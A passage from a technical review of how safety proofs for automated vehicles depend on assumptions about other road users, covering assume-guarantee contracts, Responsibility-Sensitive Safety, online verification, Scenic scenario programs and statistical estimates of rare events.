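Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when d is zero, 0.40 when d equals h and 0.99 when d is three times h. Combinations with a near-collision become very unlikely, and the robot follows its own part of the most likely combination.

Trautman compared several planners in 488 runs in a busy Caltech cafeteria. At close to one person per square meter, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. One robot that did not expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to avoid them, so assuming that people won't move aside can itself create a hazard.

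These runs are good evidence of how people usually behave, but a proof needs an assumption that always holds, and someone looking at a phone may not move aside. Trautman's robot is designed to detect this as it approaches and go around the person, which is sensible but not a guarantee.

### Meeting a contract by breaking its assumption

Engineers can give a controller more freedom to act by assuming that other road users behave well. But the controller may then satisfy its contract by making the assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player is injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player.

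Their technical example involves requests and grants, which could be button presses and green lights at a pedestrian crossing. The contract assumes that someone will always press the button again eventually, but never before the light has turned green. It guarantees a green light immediately after each press. A signal that never turns green satisfies this contract because the assumption then always fails. After the first press, either someone presses again too soon or nobody ever presses again.

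A car could satisfy its contract by making the contract's assumption false. Suppose the contract guarantees no collision, assuming that the car behind is always at least 15 m back. If the car changes lanes 8 m in front of another car, the assumption is false, and the car satisfies the contract even if it then crashes. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift that sometimes stopped and did not move again. Engineers traced the controller's steps back to the specification and found that the controller could force the environment to violate the assumptions. That controller had only 80 states, and later versions were too large to inspect by hand.

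One remedy is to consider whether the environment's assumptions or the controller's guarantees are violated first. In GR(1), a class of specifications that software can handle efficiently, the controller must meet its safety guarantees for as long as the environment meets its safety assumptions. The crossing signal now violates its contract, because it fails to respond to the first press, and this happens before anyone has pressed twice. But Bloem and colleagues show that the loophole returns if the contract guarantees only that the light will turn green eventually. The light can always turn green later, so the signal has not broken the guarantee at any given moment.

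A stricter remedy is to accept only assumptions that the environment can keep whatever the controller does, which *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls ensurable. Software can check for this by treating the controller as the environment's opponent. The crossing assumption fails because nobody can both keep pressing the button and wait for a green light that never comes. "The car behind is at least 15 m back" also fails, since another car can cut in. "The driver behind starts braking within one second when the gap is too short" passes because it concerns only what that driver does. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, but it is a useful check on assumptions about traffic.

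*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) presents an algorithm that computes the assumption. When no controller can meet a specification, the algorithm removes as few of the environment's possible moves as it can, and it may also require the environment to make some of the remaining moves again and again. From the result, engineers learn what they would need other road users to do, but not whether real road users behave that way.

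Other road users may also break an assumption when the controller has done nothing to cause it. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 or more arrive, the contract no longer requires anything, so an automatically built controller might serve none of them. Engineers would prefer a controller that responds a little more slowly. Bloem and colleagues review several methods for building such controllers and find that each falls short in at least one respect.

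Contracts can also require progress, so that a controller can't stay safe by never moving. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* includes an example in which a supervisor sends speed commands to a vehicle. From contracts for the vehicle and for the whole system, software computes what the supervisor must guarantee. The commanded speed u has to satisfy

u ≤ (d − dₛ)/Δt − ε,

where d is the distance ahead, dₛ the distance to keep, Δt the time step and ε the largest difference between the commanded and actual speeds. The supervisor must also command at least a minimum speed again and again, at moments when there is no warning. A frozen vehicle fails this second condition. But the vehicle can make progress only if such moments keep recurring, and in a dense crowd they may not.

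### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose assumptions between adversarial and cooperative ones. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalizes the legal duty of care, under which drivers must allow for other people's reasonable mistakes but not for everything others might do. Under its rules, drivers must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly, must give right of way rather than take it, and must be careful where they can't see far. They must also avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another.

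The rule against hitting someone from behind sets a minimum distance. The lead car may suddenly brake at up to a certain rate, a_max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may even accelerate at up to a_acc. It then brakes at a_min or harder. If the rear car's speed is v_r and the lead car's is v_f, the minimum distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max),

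or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the lead car covers.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s. The response time is 1 second, the acceleration limit is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The distance is then

15 + 1 + 36.1 − 14.1 ≈ 38 m.

If the lead car may stop instantly, the last term disappears and the rear car needs a gap of 52 m. If neither car accelerates and both brake at 7.5 m/s², the formula gives 15 m, as in the original two-car example. An automated car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7.5 m/s² or harder needs less than 5 m, with the other values unchanged.

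The choice of a_max, the hardest braking the proof assumes from the lead car, makes a large difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the lead car brakes harder than this, the proof fails and the cars may collide. But if a_max is infinite, drivers have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic can't flow normally. Bozga and Sifakis use that stricter rule in their proof for systems of automated vehicles.

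The RSS proof works by induction. While the gap is at least d, the situation is safe. When the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. The definition of d ensures that the cars don't collide in the meantime, and the argument starts again at the next safe moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this rule in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

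The duty to keep this distance falls entirely on the rear car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered what would happen if a lead car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind. It might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time. With the duty on the rear car, each car can work out its response to every other car separately and obey the strictest limit. This makes RSS a good example of composition, but it leaves a lead car unprotected when the car behind fails to keep its distance.

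Suppose an automated car brakes at 8 m/s² for a child in the road, and a human driver is only 20 m behind. If the human driver responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the formula allows, the rear car hits the stationary lead car at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). The lead car has followed the rules and the driver behind is to blame, but people in both cars may be hurt. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to help human drivers, therefore limits its mathematical guarantee to situations where everyone follows the rules.

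### IEEE 2846

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, covers part of this by listing the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must take into account in common driving scenarios. These assumptions are limits on, for example, how hard another car may brake or how quickly its driver responds. The standard applies to other safety models as well as RSS.

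However, IEEE 2846 does not set values for these limits. One company could assume that lead cars brake at up to 8 m/s², and another could assume 6 m/s². In the example at 15 m/s, the first company's car would stay 38 m behind the lead car and the second company's about 33 m. The standard makes this disagreement easier to see, but someone still has to find out which value fits real drivers.

### Checking plans against every legal behavior

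Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that traffic situations vary too much for engineers to verify them all in advance. They propose that the car check each planned movement while it drives. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, develops the method and tests it on a BMW. The car repeats these steps as it drives:

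1. The planning software proposes a path, which may come from a machine-learned planner.
2. The verification software calculates every place that other road users could legally reach, allowing for measurement errors.
3. It looks for a fallback path that branches off the proposed one, avoids all those places and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely.
4. If it finds a fallback, the car follows the proposed path for another cycle. Otherwise, the car takes the last fallback that the software verified.

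The car therefore always has an escape maneuver that is safe whatever other road users legally do. Pek calls this legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident provided that others obey the rules. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) points out that RSS and Althoff's earlier work both leave out accidents for which only the other party is responsible.

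In 127 experiments on a closed track, the car stayed safe even with a planner that randomly ignored obstacles. Pek also applied the method to traffic recorded around Munich. At one intersection, a planner that ignored other road users still made a safe left turn, because the verification software stopped the car for less than two seconds until the way was clear.

To find out how often the software would intervene, Pek recorded a person driving through dense traffic and ran the checks afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed. That is only 1.6%, but the drive lasted 21 minutes, so there were nearly five failed checks a minute, many of them close together. Pek examined each one:

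| Cause of the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The sensor data were too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| The prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The software failed to solve the planning problem | 14 | No |
| Another car left the mapped road | 7 | No |

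The 33 right-of-way failures occurred because the software did not yet include the rule that other cars had to yield to the BMW, so it predicted that they might turn in front of it. Adding the rule would remove these false alarms, but the proof would then depend on other drivers yielding.

Pek reports no case in which the software wrongly rated a situation as safe. However, "safe" here means safe if everyone obeys the rules, so this result doesn't cover danger from people who break them.

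In one of the Munich recordings, a pedestrian looking at a phone walked along the sidewalk and then suddenly crossed the road. Pek's rules forbid pedestrians to cross in front of passing vehicles, so a prediction that assumed legal behavior would not have included this crossing. Pek removed that rule for this pedestrian before running the test, and the car slowed down in time. Pek suggests that separate prediction software could decide when to drop a rule. The pedestrian's safety would then depend on that software, which the proof does not cover.

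### Contracts that allow for rule-breakers

*Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) defines contracts for traffic in which people sometimes break the law. Each road user ranks goals such as safety, obeying the law and avoiding deadlock. An automated car assumes that others put safety first and usually, but not always, obey the law. It guarantees that it will never make a collision inevitable. It also guarantees that it will obey the law unless doing so would make a collision inevitable or breaking it would safely end a deadlock.

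This allows for a driver who crosses the center line to pass a parked truck, which a model where everyone strictly obeys the law would exclude. A group of road users is compatible if each one's guarantees match what the others assume. A road user who breaks a guarantee, making another's assumption false, is to blame for the result.

Even compatible cars can collide, as one of the paper's examples shows. Debris blocks one car's lane. That car can stay where it is or pass the debris on the wrong side of the road, while an oncoming car can keep its speed or accelerate. Each car scores the outcomes according to its own ranking of goals:

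| Oncoming car | Blocked car stays | Blocked car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | Oncoming 6, blocked 3 | Oncoming 6, blocked 6 |
| Accelerates | Oncoming 7, blocked 3 | Collision: both 0 |

There are two stable outcomes, in which neither car can do better by changing only its own choice. In one the blocked car passes and the oncoming car keeps its speed, and in the other the blocked car stays and the oncoming car accelerates. If each car aims for the outcome it prefers, the blocked car passes, the oncoming car accelerates and they collide. Neither choice alone makes a collision inevitable, so each car has arguably kept its main guarantee. Phan-Minh and colleagues suggest that the cars communicate, follow a convention or choose the cautious option.

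A similar collision can happen because of a mistaken belief. Two cars approach a yellow light, and one wrongly expects it to turn red soon. That car slows down and assumes the other will too. The other car correctly expects the light to stay yellow, assumes both will continue, and drives on. They collide, although each chose the best action given its beliefs. In STAMP's terms, one car's process model is wrong and each has a wrong model of the other. An analyst could find this hazard by giving each car its own variable for the state of the light. The hazard would not appear in a model with a single variable that both cars read correctly.

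These examples involve only automated cars that know each other's rankings. Phan-Minh and colleagues leave games between an automated car and a human driver, whose priorities are less clear, to future work.

### What traffic data could settle

Much of this disagreement is about measurable facts, such as how hard drivers brake, how closely they follow and how often pedestrians cross illegally. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites a study that calibrated it with recordings of ordinary driving.

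Testing assumptions should take much less data than testing whole vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to repeat those miles whenever they changed the planning software. But every hard stop by any car provides evidence about the braking limit. If researchers recorded a million independent hard stops and none exceeded 8 m/s², they could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million do.

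Researchers would also need to know which violations happen together. If a lead car stops dead, it violates the assumption about its braking. But a follower 38 m behind may still be safe, since the follower in the original two-car example needs only 30 m to stop. The situation becomes dangerous when the follower is also distracted or the road is icy. Separate statistics on braking, distraction and ice would not show how often they coincide. Crash reports would help identify dangerous combinations, but they leave out the times when the same combination did no harm.

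Recordings of today's traffic also may not show how people will behave around automated cars, since a new machine can change people's habits, as Jackson warned. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one driving policy may be wrong for another, because the new policy might confuse human drivers. Researchers could check for such changes by recording how people behave around automated and human-driven cars on the same streets, and repeating this as automated cars become more common.

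## Programs that describe scenarios as environment models

Traffic recordings can show how hard drivers brake and how late they react. To put those facts into a test, engineers can write a scenario program, which is code that defines a probability distribution over scenes and behaviors. The main example here is Scenic, a language that began at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used the language to generate training images for a neural network that detects cars, and they point out that the same programs can serve as environment models.

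Scenic runs in a closed control loop with a simulator. At each time step, Scenic selects an action for every road user, the simulator computes the physical result, and Scenic reads back the new positions before selecting the next actions.

### The two cars as a program

The two-car example takes about a dozen lines in Scenic's current syntax. A complete version would also name a map file.

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model

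gap = Range(10, 30)
reaction = Range(0.5, 1.5)

behavior StopAfter(delay):
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=15) for delay seconds
    while True:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)

lead = new Car with speed 15, with behavior StopAfter(1)
ego = new Car behind lead by gap, with speed 15,
    with behavior StopAfter(1 + reaction)

require (distance from lead to intersection) > 100
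require[0.9] gap >= 15
terminate when ego.speed < 0.1
```

The `model` line loads a library of roads, cars and common driving behaviors. `Range(10, 30)` draws a number between 10 and 30, with every value equally likely. Scenic draws `gap` once per scene, so `gap` has the same value wherever it appears. The next line draws the follower's reaction time, in seconds, in the same way.

`StopAfter` describes a driver who follows the lane at 15 m/s until the delay is over, then brakes fully. The lead car brakes after one second, and the follower brakes `reaction` seconds later.

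The two `new Car` statements create the objects. The program doesn't specify the lead car's position, so Scenic puts it at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. The follower starts `gap` meters behind it. Scenic uses the name `ego` for the object at the center of the scenario, usually the vehicle under test.

The first `require` is a hard requirement that keeps the stop away from junctions. The second is a soft requirement, which Scenic enforces with probability 0.9 and otherwise ignores, so at least 90% of the scenes will have a gap of 15 m or more. The last line ends the run when the follower has stopped.

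The braking rate of 7.5 m/s² does not appear in the program because Scenic leaves physics to the simulator. `SetBrakeAction(1)` only presses the pedal, and the simulator's model of the car and the road determines how quickly the car slows. The program therefore contains only part of the environment model.

### From the program to a probability

Scenic generates scenes by rejection sampling. It draws all the random values, checks the requirements, and starts again if the scene breaks one. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts per scene in the reasonable scenarios they tried, which took a few seconds. If no scene can meet the requirements, as with `require gap >= 40` here, the program has the same fault as a contract with no legal environment, and the sampling never succeeds.

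Suppose the simulator brakes both cars at 7.5 m/s². They then collide exactly when

gap < 15 × reaction,

because the follower covers 15 m for each second its driver takes to react. With no requirement on the gap, the cars collide in 26% of scenes. The success rate depends on how the engineers treat the 15 m condition:

| Treatment of "the gap is at least 15 m" | Runs that count as successes |
|---|---|
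| Left out | 74% |
| Soft requirement, as in the program | 86% |
| Hard requirement | 87.5% |
| Assumption in a contract | 90.6% |

The same condition gives different success rates when written as a hard requirement and as a contract assumption. If the condition is a minimum gap, Scenic discards the runs with shorter gaps and calculates the rate from the rest, while a contract counts those runs as successes, even if they end in a crash. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether each condition was a requirement or an assumption.

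Scenic discards the whole simulation if a requirement that applies throughout the run fails at any step, so such requirements need particular care. An engineer who wrote `require always (distance from ego to lead) > 5` would discard every simulation with a collision, and the system under test would get a perfect score.

A contract's assumption only specifies which environments are allowed. A scenario program also gives how often each allowed situation occurs, in code that other people can check and change. For example, a traffic researcher might object that some drivers take 2.5 seconds to react, which could be checked against data. Changing 1.5 to 2.5 in the program, with the hard requirement on the gap, raises the share of collisions from 12.5% to 50%.

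The car industry has its own standard language for describing scenarios, OpenSCENARIO DSL, from the standards body ASAM. The version 2.1 specification describes it as a constraint-based language in which one scenario can cover many concrete cases (ASAM, 2024). For example, a constraint could limit the gap to between 10 m and 30 m. This determines which scenes are possible but not how likely each one is, so calculating a collision probability also requires a probability distribution over the scenes.

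### Contracts over scenario programs

*ScenicProver* combines Scenic with assume-guarantee contracts for the parts of a system. In its first case study, an emergency-braking system must keep a car more than 5 m from the car in front. A radar, a laser and a machine-learned camera system each measure the distance, and the software uses the median of the three readings.

The radar's hypothetical manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide. The laser has the same guarantee when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate too, whatever the camera reports. A computer-checked proof, written in the language Lean, covers the scenes that meet both conditions. These scenes make up 35% of the distribution, so the tool can use all its simulation time on the other 65%.

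After eight hours of simulation, the tool established that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs, with 99.8% confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, the same time gave 91.55%. The higher figure combines two bounds, since perception is accurate in at least 95.59% of runs and full braking works in at least 99%. The tool adds the two failure rates:

4.41% + 1% = 5.41%.

This is safe even if the failures are related, because adding the rates allows for the worst case, in which the two failures never happen in the same run.

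The result depends on many assumptions, including the 99% for the brakes, the sensor guarantees and a perfectly accurate speedometer. The contract also assumes that neither car exceeds 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h) or loses more than 0.9 m/s in one time step, which excludes a lead car that hits a wall. Each simulated sensor adds an error to the true distance instead of processing images or echoes. *ScenicProver* prints such assumptions next to the result, which makes them easier to challenge, and acknowledges that the guarantee holds only for the simulated system.

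In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. The bound is 99.81% with the proofs and 99.61% without them, both at 99.9% confidence. The drone never failed in either set of simulations. After n runs without a failure, the lower bound at confidence c is

(1 − c)^(1/n),

which gives 99.61% for 1,752 runs. The compositional analysis used 1,738 simulations and also counted 1,980 sampled scenes as successes without simulating them, because the proof covered them. With 3,718 successes, the formula gives 99.81%. The whole improvement comes from the proof, which is only as good as the assumed sensor and flight limits.

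The simulations outside those limits run the complete drone, so, as in the fire study, they can reveal a bad interaction that nobody named. The proofs are becoming quicker to write. People wrote the braking system's proofs by hand, which took significant time, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes.

### From simulation to a test track

In an early experiment, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) checked whether failures found in simulation with Scenic would also happen with a real car. In the scenario, an automated car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and then walks on. A short Scenic program drew values for how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds).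 The simulator used a detailed digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California.

A run was unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose seven cases and repeated them on the track, with a car running the open-source driving software Apollo and a dummy on a motorized platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
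|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe, five were, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs predicted to be safe, 14 were. The simulation was clearly informative, but there were few runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct predictions would be about 24% to 91% for the unsafe predictions and 68% to almost 100% for the safe ones.

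Simulation and track tests agreed less closely on distances than on safety verdicts. In the one safe prediction that failed, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 m. In five track runs of another case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m. Some of this variation arose because the test equipment required a person to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

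To separate the causes, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again with the timing they had measured. The real and simulated paths still differed by the equivalent of 5 to 11 meters or seconds at the worst point. The team concluded that the simulation was good enough for choosing track tests but not for deriving guarantees about the real car.

They also looked for the cause of each of the six unsafe runs. In four, the planning software alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass. In the collision, the car failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the remaining run, the software wrongly expected the pedestrian to walk around the car. Most of these failures depend on how the car and a hesitating person respond to each other. This supports the view that an environment model can expose interaction hazards, although the simulated pedestrian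 hesitated only because someone had written that behavior into the program.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined where the gap between simulation and reality comes from by running hundreds of matched tests with a small model car on indoor tracks. They compared pure simulation, a real car with simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual obstacles added to its real sensor data, and fully real runs. Differences in what the car sensed changed its behavior more than differences in how it moved. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data came closest to reality. A model car indoors is a limited test, but the result suggests that simulating the brakes more accurately would leave much of the gap in place.

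The wider literature rarely examines how a discrepancy affects safety. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor accuracy, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic the images look can't show whether a simulator misses real failures and so gives false confidence. Practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, still consider fidelity an unsolved problem and say that shadows, reflections and sensor behavior are hard to reproduce.

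### Scenarios written by language models

Writing scenario programs takes skill and time, and crash reports describe thousands of interactions that could become tests. Several groups now use language models to write the programs from these reports.

In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the text and sketches from US crash reports. The model filled in a fixed form with the weather, road, vehicle movements and traffic violations, and ordinary software turned the form into a Scenic program. On 50 reports, the forms were 99% accurate compared with versions written by people. Weather and road layout were always right, and the other two parts were 97% and 98% accurate.

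Success rates are lower when the language model has to write the code itself. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that writes a program piece by piece, looking up examples and documentation. The 123 test scenarios came from vehicle regulations, a driving benchmark and US government descriptions of crashes. About 76% of the system's programs compiled, against 30% and 16% for two earlier approaches, and its overall accuracy score was 58%. These figures are not comparable with the 99%, which measures how well a model extracts facts, not whether it can write a working program. *ScenicRules* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a program from a summary of a collision report in about 30 seconds, and that people usually need to make only minor corrections. The models in both papers are well behind the current frontier, so the success rates probably understate what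 is now possible.

A better model can't recover facts that the crash report leaves out. If a report gives no speed, Safa and colleagues' software defaults to 10 m/s, which its templates can vary between 8 and 12 m/s. If the report doesn't give the vehicles' relative directions, the software has them approach head-on, as the riskiest arrangement. These defaults are reasonable for a stress test, but unless the program marks them, a reader can't tell them from facts that an investigator recorded.

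### Who chooses the distributions

Whoever writes the program chooses the distributions. In the track study, the researchers decided that the pedestrian would wait between 7 and 15 seconds, with every value equally likely. The 2% of unsafe cases is therefore a share of that range, not an estimate of how often real pedestrians would be in danger. Similarly, the proof about the braking system covers 35% of scenes, but that figure depends on the mix of weather and vehicle widths that the scenario program assumes, and it would be lower in a rainier city.

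A wrong distribution does less harm when the aim is only to find failures than when it is to estimate their probability. To find failures, the range has to include the dangerous values, but search algorithms can look for them however unlikely the program makes them. An estimate of failure probability also depends on how often each value occurs and which values occur together.

The two-car program draws the gap and the reaction time independently, but real drivers may not behave that way. Suppose drivers who react more slowly leave longer gaps, so that reaction times rise from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds exactly in step with gaps from 10 m to 30 m. The cars then never collide, even without any requirement on the gap. If the drivers who react most slowly instead leave the shortest gaps, the cars collide in 36% of scenes, compared with 26% in the original program. The gap and the reaction time each have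 the same distribution in all three cases.

Engineers can check some of these choices against data. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses a Scenic program as a query to find matching scenes in labeled real recordings. Engineers could use such a query to check whether short gaps are as common on the road as in the program. But the method covers only single moments, so it could not measure how long the driver behind takes to react.

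## How much of the environment the models leave out

Traffic recordings can correct a reaction time that is already in a scenario program, but they can't add a variable that nobody included. Each new variable takes work to model, so engineers always leave some out. Leveson says no complete model exists for complex physical systems. A proof doesn't need one, but it would help to know how much engineers leave out and how much work including more would take.

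### What published proofs assume

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed the assumptions behind proofs about computer-controlled machines such as cars and drones. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 (43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on checking systems during operation) and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

They use a formula to connect a proof about a model to a fact about the deployed system:

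(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Here m is the model and x is the material engineers prepared in advance, such as training data. The real system is w, its environment during operation is e, and u is all four together. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model has the proved property Ĝ, and the assumptions A hold for this model and this system, then the real system has the corresponding property G. In the two-car example, Ĝ is that the modeled cars never touch, and A includes the limit on how hard the lead car brakes.

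The implication is only valid if A contains every assumption the argument needs.

To code the papers, Li and colleagues first marked each guarantee and the assumptions it depended on, including implicit ones. They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, such as "sensing" or "human behavior", and grouped the tags into four categories. The 423 assumptions received 637 tags, and the shares below are shares of those tags.

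| Category | Share | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling | 53.8% | How the model simplifies the system (35.5%), whether it is accurate (14.3%), properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Fixed tools and data such as simulators (10.0%), environment and other agents (7.1%), human behavior, faults |
| Physical | 18.7% | Starting conditions (6.0%), physical dynamics, limits of motors and brakes, timing |
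| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing, perception |

Li and colleagues put perception and human behavior at less than 6% each. In the category totals, human behavior and faults together account for the remaining 1.9% of external constraints, or about a dozen tags, so at most around 3% of the assumptions are about what people do. About one in nine assumptions concerns the environment or other agents.

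These shares don't show that the proofs ignore the environment. A model of two cars may include a driver's reaction time, and a coder could still reasonably tag the whole model as a simplification. Li and colleagues warn that this tag may have become a catch-all, and they also excluded research on how people interact with machines from the survey. The number of assumptions is a poor measure of coverage, since the single assumption that "other cars may do anything physically possible" covers more situations than twenty narrow ones. The survey also couldn't count conditions that neither the papers' authors nor the coders thought of.

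In the survey, perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting feasibility or performance guarantees, even though missing an obstacle can cause a crash. Unstated assumptions could explain this only if they go unstated more often in safety papers. Li and colleagues ask researchers to state such conditions explicitly. Their example is a proof that holds if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which engineers can check against a log.

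### Estimating events nobody has seen

Statisticians can estimate how often something new will turn up, even though they can't say what it will be. The Good–Turing rule, which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If a log contains n events and f₁ of them are the only one of their type, the probability that the next event is of a new type is about

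f₁ / n.

If a fleet has logged 10,000 events and 200 of them are of types seen only once, the rule gives 200/10,000, so about 2% of future events will be of a new type. Each of those 200 events has no match among the other 9,999, so an event chosen at random from the log has a 2% chance of being of a type absent from the rest. The next event has almost the same chance of being of a type absent from the log.

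*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the rule's worst-case expected squared error at about 0.62/n. For 10,000 events, this means a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points. But the calculation assumes that events are independent and that their distribution doesn't change. One storm can produce fifty related events in an afternoon, and people may drive differently once automated cars are common.

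The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) analyzed 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting them by activity gave 14 types, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each refinement increased the share of situations with too few examples. With still finer categories, about 95% of the probability was in types with fewer than five examples.

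The same would happen with a driving log. "A car cuts in" might appear thousands of times, while "a car cuts in on a wet bend as the follower accelerates" appears once. It makes sense to split a type only where the difference changes what the automated car should do, but engineers may not know in advance which differences those are. If the log doesn't record ice, stops on icy and dry roads will count as the same type, and engineers won't be able to tell from the rule that anything is missing.

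### Heavy tails and test mileage

Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if real-world surprises have a heavy tail, developers who drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on may never make a vehicle safe enough. A heavy tail means that a large share of the surprises are of types that are each extremely rare.

Two imaginary fleets each drive 10 million miles and meet one dangerous surprise per 100,000 miles, or about 100 in total for each fleet. Each fleet's operator fixes all of them.

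| | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each type | Once per million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| Types found and fixed | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Surprises eliminated | Nearly 100% | About 0.1% |

The second fleet is hardly any safer after a hundred fixes. Its engineers could detect this with the Good–Turing rule, because almost every surprise in their log would be the only one of its type. In the first fleet's log, each type would appear about ten times.

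It is still unclear how heavy the tail is in real traffic. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that nobody had rigorously defined the problem. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that one family of heavy-tailed curves fits recordings of human and automated driving from several continents, including rare, dangerous events. Crash rates simulated from the curves were consistent with real crash statistics. This is encouraging for quantities that engineers already measure, because they can extrapolate from ordinary braking to extreme braking. It doesn't help with new kinds of event, such as a mattress in the road, which a curve fitted to braking can't predict.

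Engineers might instead measure the overall danger without identifying its causes. Counting deaths per mile requires no list of surprises, so it works even with a heavy tail, but it takes a lot of driving. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a fleet needs about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that developers would need hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would take the fleets of the time decades or centuries. Fleets have since grown. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, so the lower end of that range is now within reach.

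Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned that new software can make those miles irrelevant, and Koopman (2025), in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that changes in the environment can too. A reply in the same discussion accepts this but defends the calculation as a test of companies' claims. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even assuming nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

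Contracts avoid part of the heavy-tail problem, because many different causes can have the same effect on a component. Whether the lead car brakes for a child, a mattress or a horse, the follower's proof depends only on the gap and the distance the lead car needs to stop. The proof fails when an unexpected event affects the follower in another way, for example if a mattress falls off the lead car and lands in the gap.

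### Learning the environment from data

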